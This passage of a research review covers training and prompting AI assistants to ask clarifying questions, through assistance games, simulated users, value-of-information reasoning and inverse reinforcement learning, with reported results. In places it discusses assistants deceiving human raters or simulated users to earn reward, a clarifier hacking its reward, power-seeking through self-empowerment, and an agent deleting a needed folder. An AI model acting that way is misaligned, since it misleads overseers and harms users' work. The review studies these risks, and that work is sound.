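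The goal was also unusually easy to score, because the blueprint is complete and fixed throughout the episode, and a program can count every wrong block. A programmer who asks for a cleaner repository has no complete, fixed specification that a program could check the result against.

### A recipe for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers could apply the method to language models, but they did not test this. The two players' actions are the messages in a conversation. A developer writes a large collection of task descriptions and draws one for each conversation. A language model playing the user receives the description, while the assistant receives only the simulated user's messages. At the end, another language model judges whether the assistant completed the task. For code, hidden tests could replace the description and the judge.

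In the repository example, the description might read "Remove the dead code, but keep the experiments folder, because I need it for Thursday's demonstration." The simulated user opens with "clean up". An assistant that deletes the folder gets a low score, while one that asks about it first can learn that the user needs it. Over many conversations with different answers, the assistant should learn to ask questions whose answers would affect its work.

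The recipe hides the goal from the assistant but not from the scorer, so it still needs a verifier. If the description of the goal leaves out the folder, the judge has no basis for penalising the assistant for deleting it, and the simulated user may invent an answer when the assistant asks about it. Hidden tests would also miss the deletion if none of them involves the folder. Developers would therefore have to check and harden these scorers just as they do in ordinary outcome training. The recipe's added benefit is that the assistant practises finding out what someone wants.

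Laidlaw and colleagues also expect the recipe to reduce deception. In RLHF an assistant can earn reward by fooling the human rater, but here fooling the simulated user earns none, because the judge compares the work with the original description. The judge must be able to see the work, though, since one that reads the conversation but never opens the repository would accept a false summary as readily as the user does.

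### Language models trained with hidden goals

A similar method had appeared two months before the recipe. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), to help simulated users write documents, write code and solve maths problems. GPT-4o-mini played the user, with a goal that the assistant couldn't see. To score a response, they simulated the next few turns of the conversation and rated the result, so a question could earn reward for the better work it led to. The score had three parts:

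reward = match with a reference solution − penalty for length + judge's rating of engagement

In one coding problem, the user asked for a function to split a text file into words. Without asking, the original model wrote code that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words. The trained model first asked about these choices, and its code passed every test.

Wu and colleagues compared the trained models with the original model and with a version that had instructions to ask questions:

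| Model | Documents: similarity to target | Code: tests passed | Maths: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Original, told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Trained with PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| Trained on pairs of better and worse responses | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The second row shows that an instruction, which takes almost no effort to add, achieved between a quarter and a half of the best improvement on each task. Training added a further 3 to 4 points. On the document task, Wu and colleagues also trained models rewarded only for the immediate response, and these did worse than the models whose rewards took later turns into account.

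In a user study, 201 people wrote documents, each with one of the assistants. Compared with the original model, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. It was also faster to use than the version with instructions, which often asked unnecessary questions. But one participant complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

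A result from Wu and colleagues bears on Shah's worry that a network will learn a rule that fits only its training tasks. They asked a model trained on coding both clear and ambiguous questions about short texts. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions and about 28% of the clear ones, compared with 16% and about 10% for the original model. So it had learned something about ambiguity that carried over to a new kind of task, but it had also become more likely to ask in general. The test did not vary how serious a wrong answer would be, so it can't show whether the model weighs the value of asking.

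### Who plays the user

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the recipe. They took real conversations with chatbots and had a language model summarise what each user wanted. The simulated user and two judge models saw the summary, but the assistant, a 3-billion-parameter model, did not. They trained the assistant with GRPO on conversations of up to five turns, and varied only the simulated user. One version was an ordinary language model instructed to play a user, and another was further trained on messages from real users.

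| Simulated user in training | Judges' score with that user, before and after training | Win rate against untrained assistant, benchmark | Win rate against untrained assistant, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 → 88.5 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Model trained on real messages | 60.9 → 82.5 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The benchmark, WildBench, uses real conversations that the researchers kept out of training. In the study with people, 283 participants worked on a piece of writing and chose between two assistants' responses at every turn. Training with the role-playing user raised the judges' score by 20 points, but participants could not tell the trained assistant from the untrained one. A developer who looked only at the training reward would have concluded that the method worked.

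In *CollabLLM*, Wu and colleagues also used a role-playing model as the user, and real people did prefer the resulting assistant. The studies differ in too many ways to say why their results differed. Wu and colleagues used a larger assistant, compared its work with reference solutions, and asked people to rate one assistant at a time. Their success shows that a role-playing user can be good enough in some set-ups, but Suh and colleagues' comparison is a better test of the simulated user because they held everything else fixed.

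Models role-playing as users are too easy to help. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) explains that developers have trained them to be good assistants, so they write cooperative, well-organised messages even when told to act as users. Real users leave things out, rephrase confusingly and get frustrated. When Suh and colleagues replaced their role-playing model with stronger ones, the assistants did not improve significantly. A larger simulated user did help if it had learned from real users' messages. Increasing its size from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate on the benchmark from 68.4% to 75.0%.

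The gains were mostly in open-ended work, which is less encouraging for coding agents. The choice of simulated user made the largest difference in creative writing and no significant difference in maths or coding. Training with the better simulated user also didn't significantly improve code correctness over the untrained assistant. Suh and colleagues suggest that when a task has a correct answer, success depends mainly on problem-solving ability. These results fit the view that verifiers are enough for such tasks, and that hidden-goal training helps where people's wishes are harder to specify. But they don't settle the case of the clean-up agent, whose code can be correct even though it deleted the wrong folder.

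The experiment also lacked a comparison that would isolate the effect of hiding the goal. Suh and colleagues did not train an otherwise identical assistant that could see the summary, or report how an untrained assistant would do if simply told to ask when unsure. Some of the improvement could have come from practice at longer conversations.

*MIMESIS* (2026) trains models of 4 and 9 billion parameters to simulate users in reinforcement learning for agents. The models learn from human conversations and reason before each message, but the agent sees only the message. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) simulates a user's beliefs and goals and uses them to produce example answers. The assistant learns from these answers by supervised training and does not have access to the simulated beliefs when deployed. UserRL, described in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026),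 trains assistants with simulated users on tasks such as travel planning and compares ways of rewarding success.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tests a simulated user that also supplies the reward, in place of a separate judge. All the trained assistants improved on the original 1.5-billion-parameter model. But this design gives up the protection against deception that Laidlaw and colleagues hoped for, because an assistant that misleads the user can earn a high reward, as it can in RLHF.

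### Helping without a score

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train agents without a simulated user or a verifier. They aim to increase a person's empowerment, which measures how much her actions affect what happens next. Formally, empowerment is the mutual information between her next action and the future state, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They use empowerment as a substitute for her unknown reward, which makes the method a special case of an assistance game.

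The coding assistant completes the predictable parts of a program and leaves the decisions to the programmer. Its training examples are made from existing programs. A language model estimates the probability of each successive piece of text, and the example ends just before the running product of these probabilities falls below a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. The running products are 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.42, so with a threshold of 0.8 the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and stop. The fourth probably involves a decision, such as which algorithm to use.

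In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained model whose suggestions had a fixed maximum length. They accepted 8.08% of the assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the untrained model's, and deleted less of the text they had accepted. The assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions. Each participant worked on one of two programming puzzles, and the assistant was trained on a language model's attempts at competition problems. The assistant only completed text, so the study provides little evidence about agents that act by themselves.

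Empowerment gives a clean-up agent some useful caution, since deleting the experiments folder takes away options the programmer had. But deleting dead code, which she wants, also takes away options, so the agent would still have to find out which ones matter to her. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge another risk, that someone could create a power-seeking agent by training an assistant to increase its own empowerment. They say their method does not pose this risk because it focuses on helping people.

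*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an explicit list of possible goals. Its framework, *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (also the title of an earlier version of the paper), drops the assumption that the goal is fixed and comes from a known set. For example, someone who starts with "buy cake ingredients" may decide on a vanilla cake for 12, then add "no dairy" after the assistant asks a question. The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant satisfies.

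Their method, GOOD, does this by prompting a language model, with no further training. The model proposes sets of goals that fit the conversation, removes unlikely ones, and compares the rest in pairs. A set's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so a set that wins three and loses one scores 0.75. The assistant acts on sets with high and reliable scores, and can ask about the others. Ma and colleagues report that GOOD followed users' intentions better than assistants without goal tracking in shopping, household robotics and coding, with language models playing the users.

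A person can read and correct this list of goals, unlike beliefs inside a network. But a score of 0.75 means that a set of goals did well against the other sets, and all of them may be wrong. It doesn't mean there is a 75% chance that the user wants those things, so the assistant can't safely use it to calculate whether a question is worth asking. Ma and colleagues don't claim that the method is optimal.

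### Scale

No one appears to have published a test of hidden-goal training on a frontier model, although a laboratory could have run one privately. The trained language-model assistants whose sizes are given above had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and Ellis and colleagues' largest had 14 billion. Ma and colleagues wrote that assistance games "have not yet been applied to modern LLM agents". The work of Wu and Suh is nearly an exception, but their assistants held conversations and did not carry out long tasks with tools. Suh and colleagues leave tool-using environments for future research.

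A larger model might need less of this training, because it already guesses people's intentions better. It might also be better at finding behaviour that pleases a simulated user but not a real one. Suh and colleagues note that the simulated user has to stay realistic during training, even as the assistant's behaviour changes. They suggest retraining the simulated user as the assistant changes, or starting simulations from parts of real conversations.

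## Experiments: agents that ask before they act

Wu, Suh and their colleagues changed a model's weights to make it better at asking questions. A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and have the agent calculate, before it acts, whether a question is worth asking.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the programmer types "clean up", and her agent assigns a 70% probability to her wanting the experiments folder deleted and 30% to her wanting it kept. The right action scores +10, the wrong one scores −20, and asking a question subtracts 1 for the time and attention it takes. If the agent acts on the more likely reading, it scores 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If it asks first and she answers accurately, it scores 10 − 1 = 9.

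Now suppose a backup lets the agent undo a wrong deletion, at a loss of 1, and then do what she wanted. Acting at once yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 1) = 9.7, so asking is no longer worthwhile, although her request is as ambiguous as before. Asking becomes better again if the loss from undoing the mistake is more than about 3.3, or if there is more than about an 8% chance that she never notices the missing folder, which would leave the loss of 20 in place.

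Many systems that ask questions try to reduce uncertainty as much as possible, without considering these consequences. The standard measure is expected information gain, the number of bits of uncertainty that an answer should remove. A 70–30 split has 0.88 bits of uncertainty, so the question about the folder scores 0.88 with or without a backup. A question about whether the programmer prefers tabs or spaces could score a full bit, even if the agent isn't going to edit any code.

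### REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the same calculation to language models. Their method, REVOIR, treats a conversation as an assistance game in which the user's intent is the hidden goal and the shared reward is the quality of the result minus the cost of the messages. At each turn, REVOIR goes through four steps:

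1. A language model lists guesses about what the user wants (five in the question-answering test below) and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The scores, scaled to add up to 1, become the weights.
2. The model proposes several questions. For each one it plays the user under every guess, writes the likely reply, updates the weights and estimates how good its response would then be. The weighted average, minus the cost of the messages, is the value of asking.
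3. It drafts a response to give immediately and scores it against every guess. If the user can correct mistakes, it adds the expected value of a second attempt.
4. It asks the best question if asking has the higher value, and otherwise acts.

For the third step, REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the largest weight. In the folder example that chance is 0.3, so the value of acting is 7 + 0.3 × (10 − 1) = 9.7, as before.

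Exact planning is intractable, so REVOIR looks only one question ahead. It also depends heavily on its list of guesses: if the programmer wants the folder deleted under every guess, asking appears to have no value. The weights are also rough, because a score out of ten only coarsely distinguishes a 3% chance from a 10% chance. In the example, without a backup, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong reading exceeds 1 in 30.

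### Breakfast for a stranger

The ADAPT benchmark tests household assistants in a text simulation with over 230 objects. The assistant gets a task such as making an omelette for breakfast, and the user has preferences that it can't see, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B and measured the share of these preferences that the finished meal satisfied. They took the results for the other assistants from the benchmark's creators:

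| Assistant | Preferences satisfied, familiar users | Preferences satisfied, new users | Questions per task, new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct (reasons in writing before each action) | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO (fine-tuned to ask) | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with example profiles | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0 |
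| Told the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences without any training, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned assistant. It was at a disadvantage because it had to ask all its questions before starting to cook, while the others could ask at any point.

The 56–59% figures depend on a list of other users' true preferences in the prompt. For familiar users, the list also includes the preferences of the user being served, so 56.0% is the fairer result. Without the list, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, still well above the fine-tuned assistant.

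REVOIR's performance also depends heavily on how it stores its guesses. The version in the table keeps a separate probability for each preference. Another version keeps a few complete profiles and weights them against each other. Without examples, that version satisfied only 33–36% of preferences, about the same as ReAct, even though it compared asking with acting in the same way. Much of the improvement therefore came from a better way to represent uncertainty.

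### When the user can correct a mistake

The other test used questions with several possible meanings, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with more than one version. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and scored the final answer from 0 to 1. In one condition the assistant's first answer was final, and in the other the user could reject it and explain what was wrong.

With Llama-3.1-8B and a final answer, REVOIR scored between 0.54 and 0.55, depending on how many words the user was willing to read and write. Answering without any questions scored 0.49, and a model that saw the correct answer and put it in its own words scored 0.62. Ordinary ReAct scored 0.54 with 3.8 questions. REVOIR scored about the same with 1.9 questions but used roughly four times as many tokens. For a small model, the calculation mostly saved the user's time but required more computing.

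When corrections became possible, REVOIR went from 5.6 questions to 2.6 questions and 1.3 corrections at the most generous word limit. ReAct asked more questions, going from 3.8 to 4.5, even though its prompt included the suggestion that it could answer sooner and rely on feedback. At the tightest limit, REVOIR replaced one question with slightly more than one correction, so total interruptions rose from 1.9 to 2.2. That can still be the better choice if a correction is no more of a burden on the user than a reply.

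REVOIR responded here to a change in how bad a mistake would be, while the ambiguity stayed the same. A rule such as "ask if the request is unclear" can't do this. REVOIR does it without any extra training because it compares asking with acting.

### Does more reasoning lead to more questions?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they respond, and a setting controls how much they write. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct on the ambiguous questions at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high. It asked very few questions at levels above low, although a model that reasons for longer might be expected to notice more ambiguity and ask about it. Its answers improved only a little with more reasoning, and not steadily. REVOIR, which used GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning switched off, gave better answers than ReAct did at any level.

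Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends, with some differences. Claude Haiku 4.5, tested with reasoning budgets from 1,024 to 12,288 tokens, asked few questions under any method, and under nearly all methods it almost stopped asking when it expected corrections. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often avoided the choice by covering several readings in one long answer. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than answers from the methods that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length. An agent that changes files has less room to hedge, because it can't both delete a folder and keep it.

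Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to improve their answer and don't consider whether they need more information. That is plausible for models whose training rewarded correct answers, but the experiment can't show that this training caused the pattern, because the researchers varied reasoning effort within finished models, whose weights and training history were the same at every level. Pretraining, preference training or the prompt could explain the pattern equally well. The prompt included an instruction to ask only if an answer would help substantially, and a model that reasons more may follow that instruction more strictly.

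To isolate the effect of outcome training, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same tasks with different rewards, then compare how often the copies ask questions at the same level of effort. A training experiment on clarifying questions comes close to this design.

### Rewarding useful questions

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about financial tables. Some questions left out a detail, such as the year, and GPT-4o played a user who knew it. Their method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to the usual score for the final answer.

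The first reward is counterfactual, because it compares the conversation with a version in which the user never replied:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

A frozen copy of the model supplies the probabilities. If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.3 to 0.9, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. A vague request for "more context" that makes the user repeat herself gains roughly nothing. The second reward depends on a label that marks each question as ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question, and loses 0.3 for asking about a clear question or failing to ask about an ambiguous one.

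Li and colleagues then removed each reward in turn:

| Rewards used in training | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Final answer and information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Final answer and ambiguity label | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The first row comes closest to a test of outcome training. The model rarely asked questions, even though a cooperative user could answer and asking could have improved the score. But it had never asked before reinforcement learning began, so the outcome reward slightly encouraged questions rather than suppressing them. The effect was probably small because reinforcement learning can only reward questions that the model happens to try. The information-gain reward has the same limitation, whereas the label penalises the model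 for staying silent. These are single training runs on one small model and one kind of task, so they don't show what outcome training does to a frontier agent.

About 16% of the questions in the dataset are ambiguous. At that rate, roughly six in ten clarifying questions from CIGAsk's trained model would go to users whose request was already clear.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar reward for agents that act through tools. They left the agent unchanged and trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model, called a clarifier, to watch its work. After each tool call, the clarifier either stays silent or asks the user a question. The reward for a question is how much the user's reply raises the probability that the clarifier gives to the user's true goal, measured as an average log-probability per token. The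 reward for staying silent is 0.

Deng and colleagues tested their clarifier with five different agents on τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline tasks. It asked 1.2 questions per task and raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3%. An untrained clarifier with 8 billion parameters asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%. The trained clarifier had learned only from retail tasks but improved success more on airline tasks, so the skill carried over to some extent.

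However, missing information explained only a small part of the failures. One agent, Qwen3-8B, succeeded on 15.4% of tasks with the vague request, 17.8% with the trained clarifier, and 18% when given the user's full intent at the start. Even a perfect questioner would help an agent this weak only a little, because most of its failures come from mistakes in carrying out the task. Stronger agents generally gained more from the clarifier.

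The clarifier could hack the reward if the simulated user was too helpful. Such a user revealed the goal in reply to any question, so the clarifier could earn a high reward without learning to ask anything useful. Deng and colleagues therefore used a strict simulated user that gave details only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

The two groups also took probabilities from different models. Deng and colleagues used the model in training, and the reward rose steadily. Li and colleagues used a frozen copy, and when they used the model in training instead, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607. The studies differ too much to say which choice is better in general.

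### Asking the agent how unsure it is

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tried an approach that needs only a prompt. At each step, the agent scores its confidence in its next action and, separately, how incomplete the user's request seems. If the incompleteness score is 0.5 or higher, the agent must ask for clarification. An agent with a single confidence score can't distinguish a hard task from a vague one, and only the vague one calls for a question.

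Matsnev tested five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, on shopping and household tasks, and removed details from half the requests. One measure combined how many vague requests the agents caught with how many of their questions were justified. On the household tasks, it was 73% higher than with a single confidence score. The shopping results varied widely between models, with GLM-4.7 catching 83% of the vague requests and GPT-5.1 only about 11%.

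Reporting two scores instead of one also seemed to distract the agents from their tasks. Mean success across all the benchmarks, including ones with no deliberately vague requests, fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. On tasks using simulated websites, it fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. In some failed runs, the agent spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on its next action. The action-confidence scores were also too high. GPT-5.1's scores exceeded its actual success rate with every prompt and on every benchmark.

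Even with accurate scores, no single threshold would be right in every case. In the folder example, an agent without a backup should ask if there is more than a 1 in 30 chance that it has misread the request. If it can undo a mistake with a loss of 1, it should never ask.

### How much of this needs assistance-game theory

| Method | What determines whether the agent asks | What training requires | Takes account of the cost of undoing a mistake |
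|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | Estimated reward from asking and from acting | No training | Yes |
| CIGAsk | Habit learned from information gain, ambiguity labels and answer scores | Correct answers and labels | No |
| Clarifier by Deng and colleagues | Habit learned from information gain | The user's true goal | No |
| Prompts by Matsnev | The agent's own report of uncertainty | No training | No |

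Only REVOIR uses an assistance game to decide what to do. CIGAsk and the clarifier use ordinary reward design. Both hide the user's intent from the model during training, as an assistance game would, but their rewards come from information theory and labelled data, so building them doesn't require knowing about assistance games. Matsnev's prompts don't use assistance-game theory at all.

Even REVOIR uses only part of the assistance-game framework. Decision theorists worked out the value of information in the 1960s, long before assistance games. REVOIR uses a fixed user model instead of a human who chooses her actions with the assistant's interpretation in mind. It keeps the shared reward, which includes a penalty for taking up the user's time, and the idea that the user's reaction to an action is evidence about her goal. That idea lets REVOIR treat acting as a way to learn, which is why its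 behaviour changed when users could correct it.

This supports a modest revival, in which engineers use the theory to decide what an agent should estimate before it acts. It gives little support to training agents in assistance games, because REVOIR involves no training. A developer could still combine the two approaches by training a model on REVOIR's decisions, so that it learned to make similar choices without simulating so many conversations, but none of these studies tested that.

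### Simulated users and cheap mistakes

Language models played the user in every conversation where the assistant asked questions in natural language. In Matsnev's tests, the environment revealed the full request when the agent asked for clarification, so the wording of the question didn't matter. Real users may misunderstand a question, give a wrong answer or change their minds.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated user with nine annotators, who read finished conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The annotators agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but they rejected only 8 of the 18 answers that it rejected. In six of the disagreements, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant.

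That is a problem for an agent that acts first and relies on corrections. In the folder example, acting first stopped being the better choice once there was an 8% chance that the programmer would miss the mistake. The sample is small, but the annotators seem to have missed mistakes more often than that. An agent that models the user as correcting every error will therefore ask too rarely.

REVOIR held up when the simulated user sometimes gave a useless reply, such as telling it to go with its best guess. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues didn't test misleading replies, which can make the agent confident in the wrong interpretation rather than leave it as uncertain as before. They say that testing with real users is an important next step.

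The mistakes also did little harm. A wrong answer lost points, and a wrong breakfast ignored someone's preference for a type of milk. In REVOIR's tests, the reward for a result was never negative, and only messages carried a penalty. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues varied how many words users would tolerate and whether they could correct an answer, but not how much damage a wrong action would do. The experiments therefore don't show whether the agent would become more careful if a mistake could destroy the only copy of someone's data.

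In long tasks, an agent may also need to ask questions partway through. REVOIR asks its questions before it starts a physical task, but a coding agent may not discover the experiments folder until it has run hundreds of commands. It would then have to decide whether to interrupt the programmer, weighing the work already done, the questions it might need to ask later and the chance that she is away from her desk. The clarifier on τ-bench can step in during a task, but its reward includes none of these factors.

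## Experiments: learning the reward for reasoning and agent tasks

An agent can weigh asking a question against acting only if it has some estimate of how good each result would be. REVOIR took that estimate from a language model's own ratings. Other researchers have gone back to inverse reinforcement learning and fit a reward function to expert solutions. They mostly want higher scores on maths, coding and writing tasks, and they write little about safety in their papers.

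### Inverse reinforcement learning on text

When a language model writes a solution, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The demonstrations are worked solutions by people or by a stronger model. Training alternates between a reward model with weights φ, which learns to score expert solutions above the policy's own attempts, and the policy with weights θ, which learns to raise its score:

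max over φ, min over θ: E[R(expert solution)] − E[R(policy's attempt)]

Updates to φ widen the gap between the two averages, and updates to θ narrow it. Plain imitation, by contrast, trains the model only on expert text, so the model gets no training in recovering from its own mistakes.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of one form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and they recover a token-by-token reward from a fine-tuned model. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward models in RLHF are also closely related to IRL, although researchers often treat RLHF and IRL as separate fields.

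*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents an IRL method meant for work that no program can check, such as analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis. Good answers in these areas vary widely, and the criteria are hard to write down. Most of the experiments still use maths problems, because researchers can measure whether the learned reward led to correct answers.

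### Learning from worked solutions

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with R-AIRL. The method's reward model, or critic, gives the probability D that a token belongs to good reasoning, and the reward is log D − log(1 − D). A token with D = 0.9 gets a reward of about 2.2, and one with D = 0.5 gets zero.

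A critic that only has to separate expert text from the model's text can succeed by recognising the expert's style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore also count the model's attempts as good if they reach the expert's final answer, and they add expert solutions with deliberate errors to the bad examples. Matching answers raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 31% to 56%, and raised the correlation between reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47.

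The method needs no separate verifier, but when a problem has a single right answer, comparing answers with an expert's is nearly the same as verifying them. That comparison isn't available for a task like cleaning up a repository, which has no final answer.

The table gives the percentage of test questions that each model answered correctly. The learned reward is the version that scores only the end of a solution.

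| Test | Model | Imitation | Learned reward | Outcome reward from a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| School maths | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| School maths | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| Mixed subjects | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| Mixed subjects | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| Mixed subjects | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
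| Medicine | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| Medicine | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| Medicine | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

The learned reward beat imitation in seven of the nine cases, by 14 to 16 points in school maths but by less than 2 points elsewhere. The verifier did better than the learned reward in all nine, although some differences were within the margin of error. These results support using a learned reward when no verifier is available, but not using one to replace a verifier that works.

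Fanconi and colleagues also tried rewarding every token, which gives the policy far more detailed feedback. With Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the school maths score to 38.4%, well below the score from imitation. They attribute the training instability to the critic's mistakes, which have more effect when every token carries a reward. In some runs, the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not.

The same critic was still useful for selecting answers. Using it to pick the best of 16 attempts by the damaged model raised accuracy from 38.4% to 55.7%. A reward model can therefore be good enough to choose among existing answers and still fail as a training target. Similarly, in the earlier theory, a learned reward's low average error did not protect the agent that maximised it.

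R-AIRL's critic might also help with monitoring, since it can show where a solution went wrong. In one test, its largest drop in reward fell within one token of an inserted error in up to 66% of solutions, compared with about 12% by chance. But the inserted errors were changed numbers and swapped arithmetic operators, and the critic had trained on errors of the same kinds, so the test gives little evidence about whether it would detect an agent's mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder.

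### A learned reward alongside a verifier

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines an outcome reward with a learned process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution as well as its end. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the demonstrations, four solutions to each of 7,000 maths problems and 7,000 coding problems.

Classical IRL updates the reward using samples from the best possible policy under the current reward, but nobody can compute that policy for a language model. rePIRL instead samples from the policy being trained and weights each attempt by exp(r)/π, where r is the attempt's learned reward and π is the probability that the policy would write it. High-reward attempts that the policy rarely writes therefore count more.

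The averages below cover five maths tests and two coding tests:

| Training | 3B model, maths | 3B model, coding | 4B model, maths | 4B model, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 22.5% | 30.5% | 34.0% |
| Imitation | 20.6% | 21.4% | 25.7% | 31.5% |
| Outcome reward | 31.7% | 24.1% | 38.4% | 35.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | 25.7% | 21.6% | 34.7% | 35.3% |
| rePIRL | 33.5% | 27.7% | 41.6% | 39.8% |

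rePIRL also had the highest averages among the other process-reward methods that Wu and colleagues tested. Its gain over the outcome reward is modest, though, and partly rests on very few questions. The text puts the 3B model's gain in maths at 2.8 points, but the main table shows 1.8. About three quarters of that comes from one exam, AIME 2024, where the score rose from 3.3% to 10.0%. That is a difference of two problems out of 30, and it only brought the model back to its score before training.

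The results also depended heavily on the verifier. The outcome reward had a weight of 1 in these runs, and the learned reward 0.05 or 0.1. Wu and colleagues also added the policy's own correct attempts to the expert solutions, which requires a way to tell which attempts are correct. Without this step, the 3B model's maths average fell to 31.7%, the same as with the outcome reward alone.

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues froze the finished reward model and used it to train a new policy with no outcome reward. The policy did about as well as one trained with a verifier, but they added a reward for correct formatting to limit reward hacking. They leave larger models and agents to future work.

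Neither study shows what would happen if a developer optimised the learned reward for much longer. R-AIRL's main training phase had 400 steps, and rePIRL went through its data twice. Both studies also kept the saved policy that did best on a validation set with known answers. This is sensible, but it hides any later decline, and a developer who can't check answers could not do it.

### Tasks with no answer key

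Cai and colleagues studied a setting closer to open-ended work. In their method, RARO, one language model serves as both policy and critic. The critic receives an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, and earns reward for identifying the expert's. The policy earns reward when the critic chooses the wrong answer. The critic can also declare a tie, which keeps training stable once the two answers are about equally good.

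On a number puzzle, RARO scored 54.4%, compared with 40.7% for imitation and 57.7% for training with a verifier. On harder maths with a 7-billion-parameter model, RARO trailed training with a verifier by more, scoring 57.5% against 66.2%. On poetry, which has no verifier, GPT-5 preferred RARO's poem to the expert's 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for imitation.

That is the best evidence here that IRL can improve work that no program can check. But GPT-5 was the only judge, and judge models have biases. The method also rewards the policy for output that passes for the expert's, not for finding out what a particular reader wants. Cai and colleagues list efficiency and wider use among RARO's expected benefits but do not claim that it makes models safer.

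*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) learns reward functions that are more useful for oversight because people can read them. A language model writes candidate reward functions as code, and an evolutionary search improves them until they fit the expert's behaviour. The tests included AndroidWorld, a set of tasks for agents that operate a phone. If the learned code for a repository clean-up gave points for passing tests and removing files, an engineer could see that it had no penalty for deleting unfinished work. A person's behaviour can still fit more than one goal, but readable code lets people see which one the method chose.

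### Reward models that disagree

Engineers can also act on their uncertainty about a learned reward. They usually train an ensemble of reward models, using different samples of the data or different starting points, and measure uncertainty by the spread of the models' scores. They can then compute a pessimistic score by subtracting some of that spread from the average.

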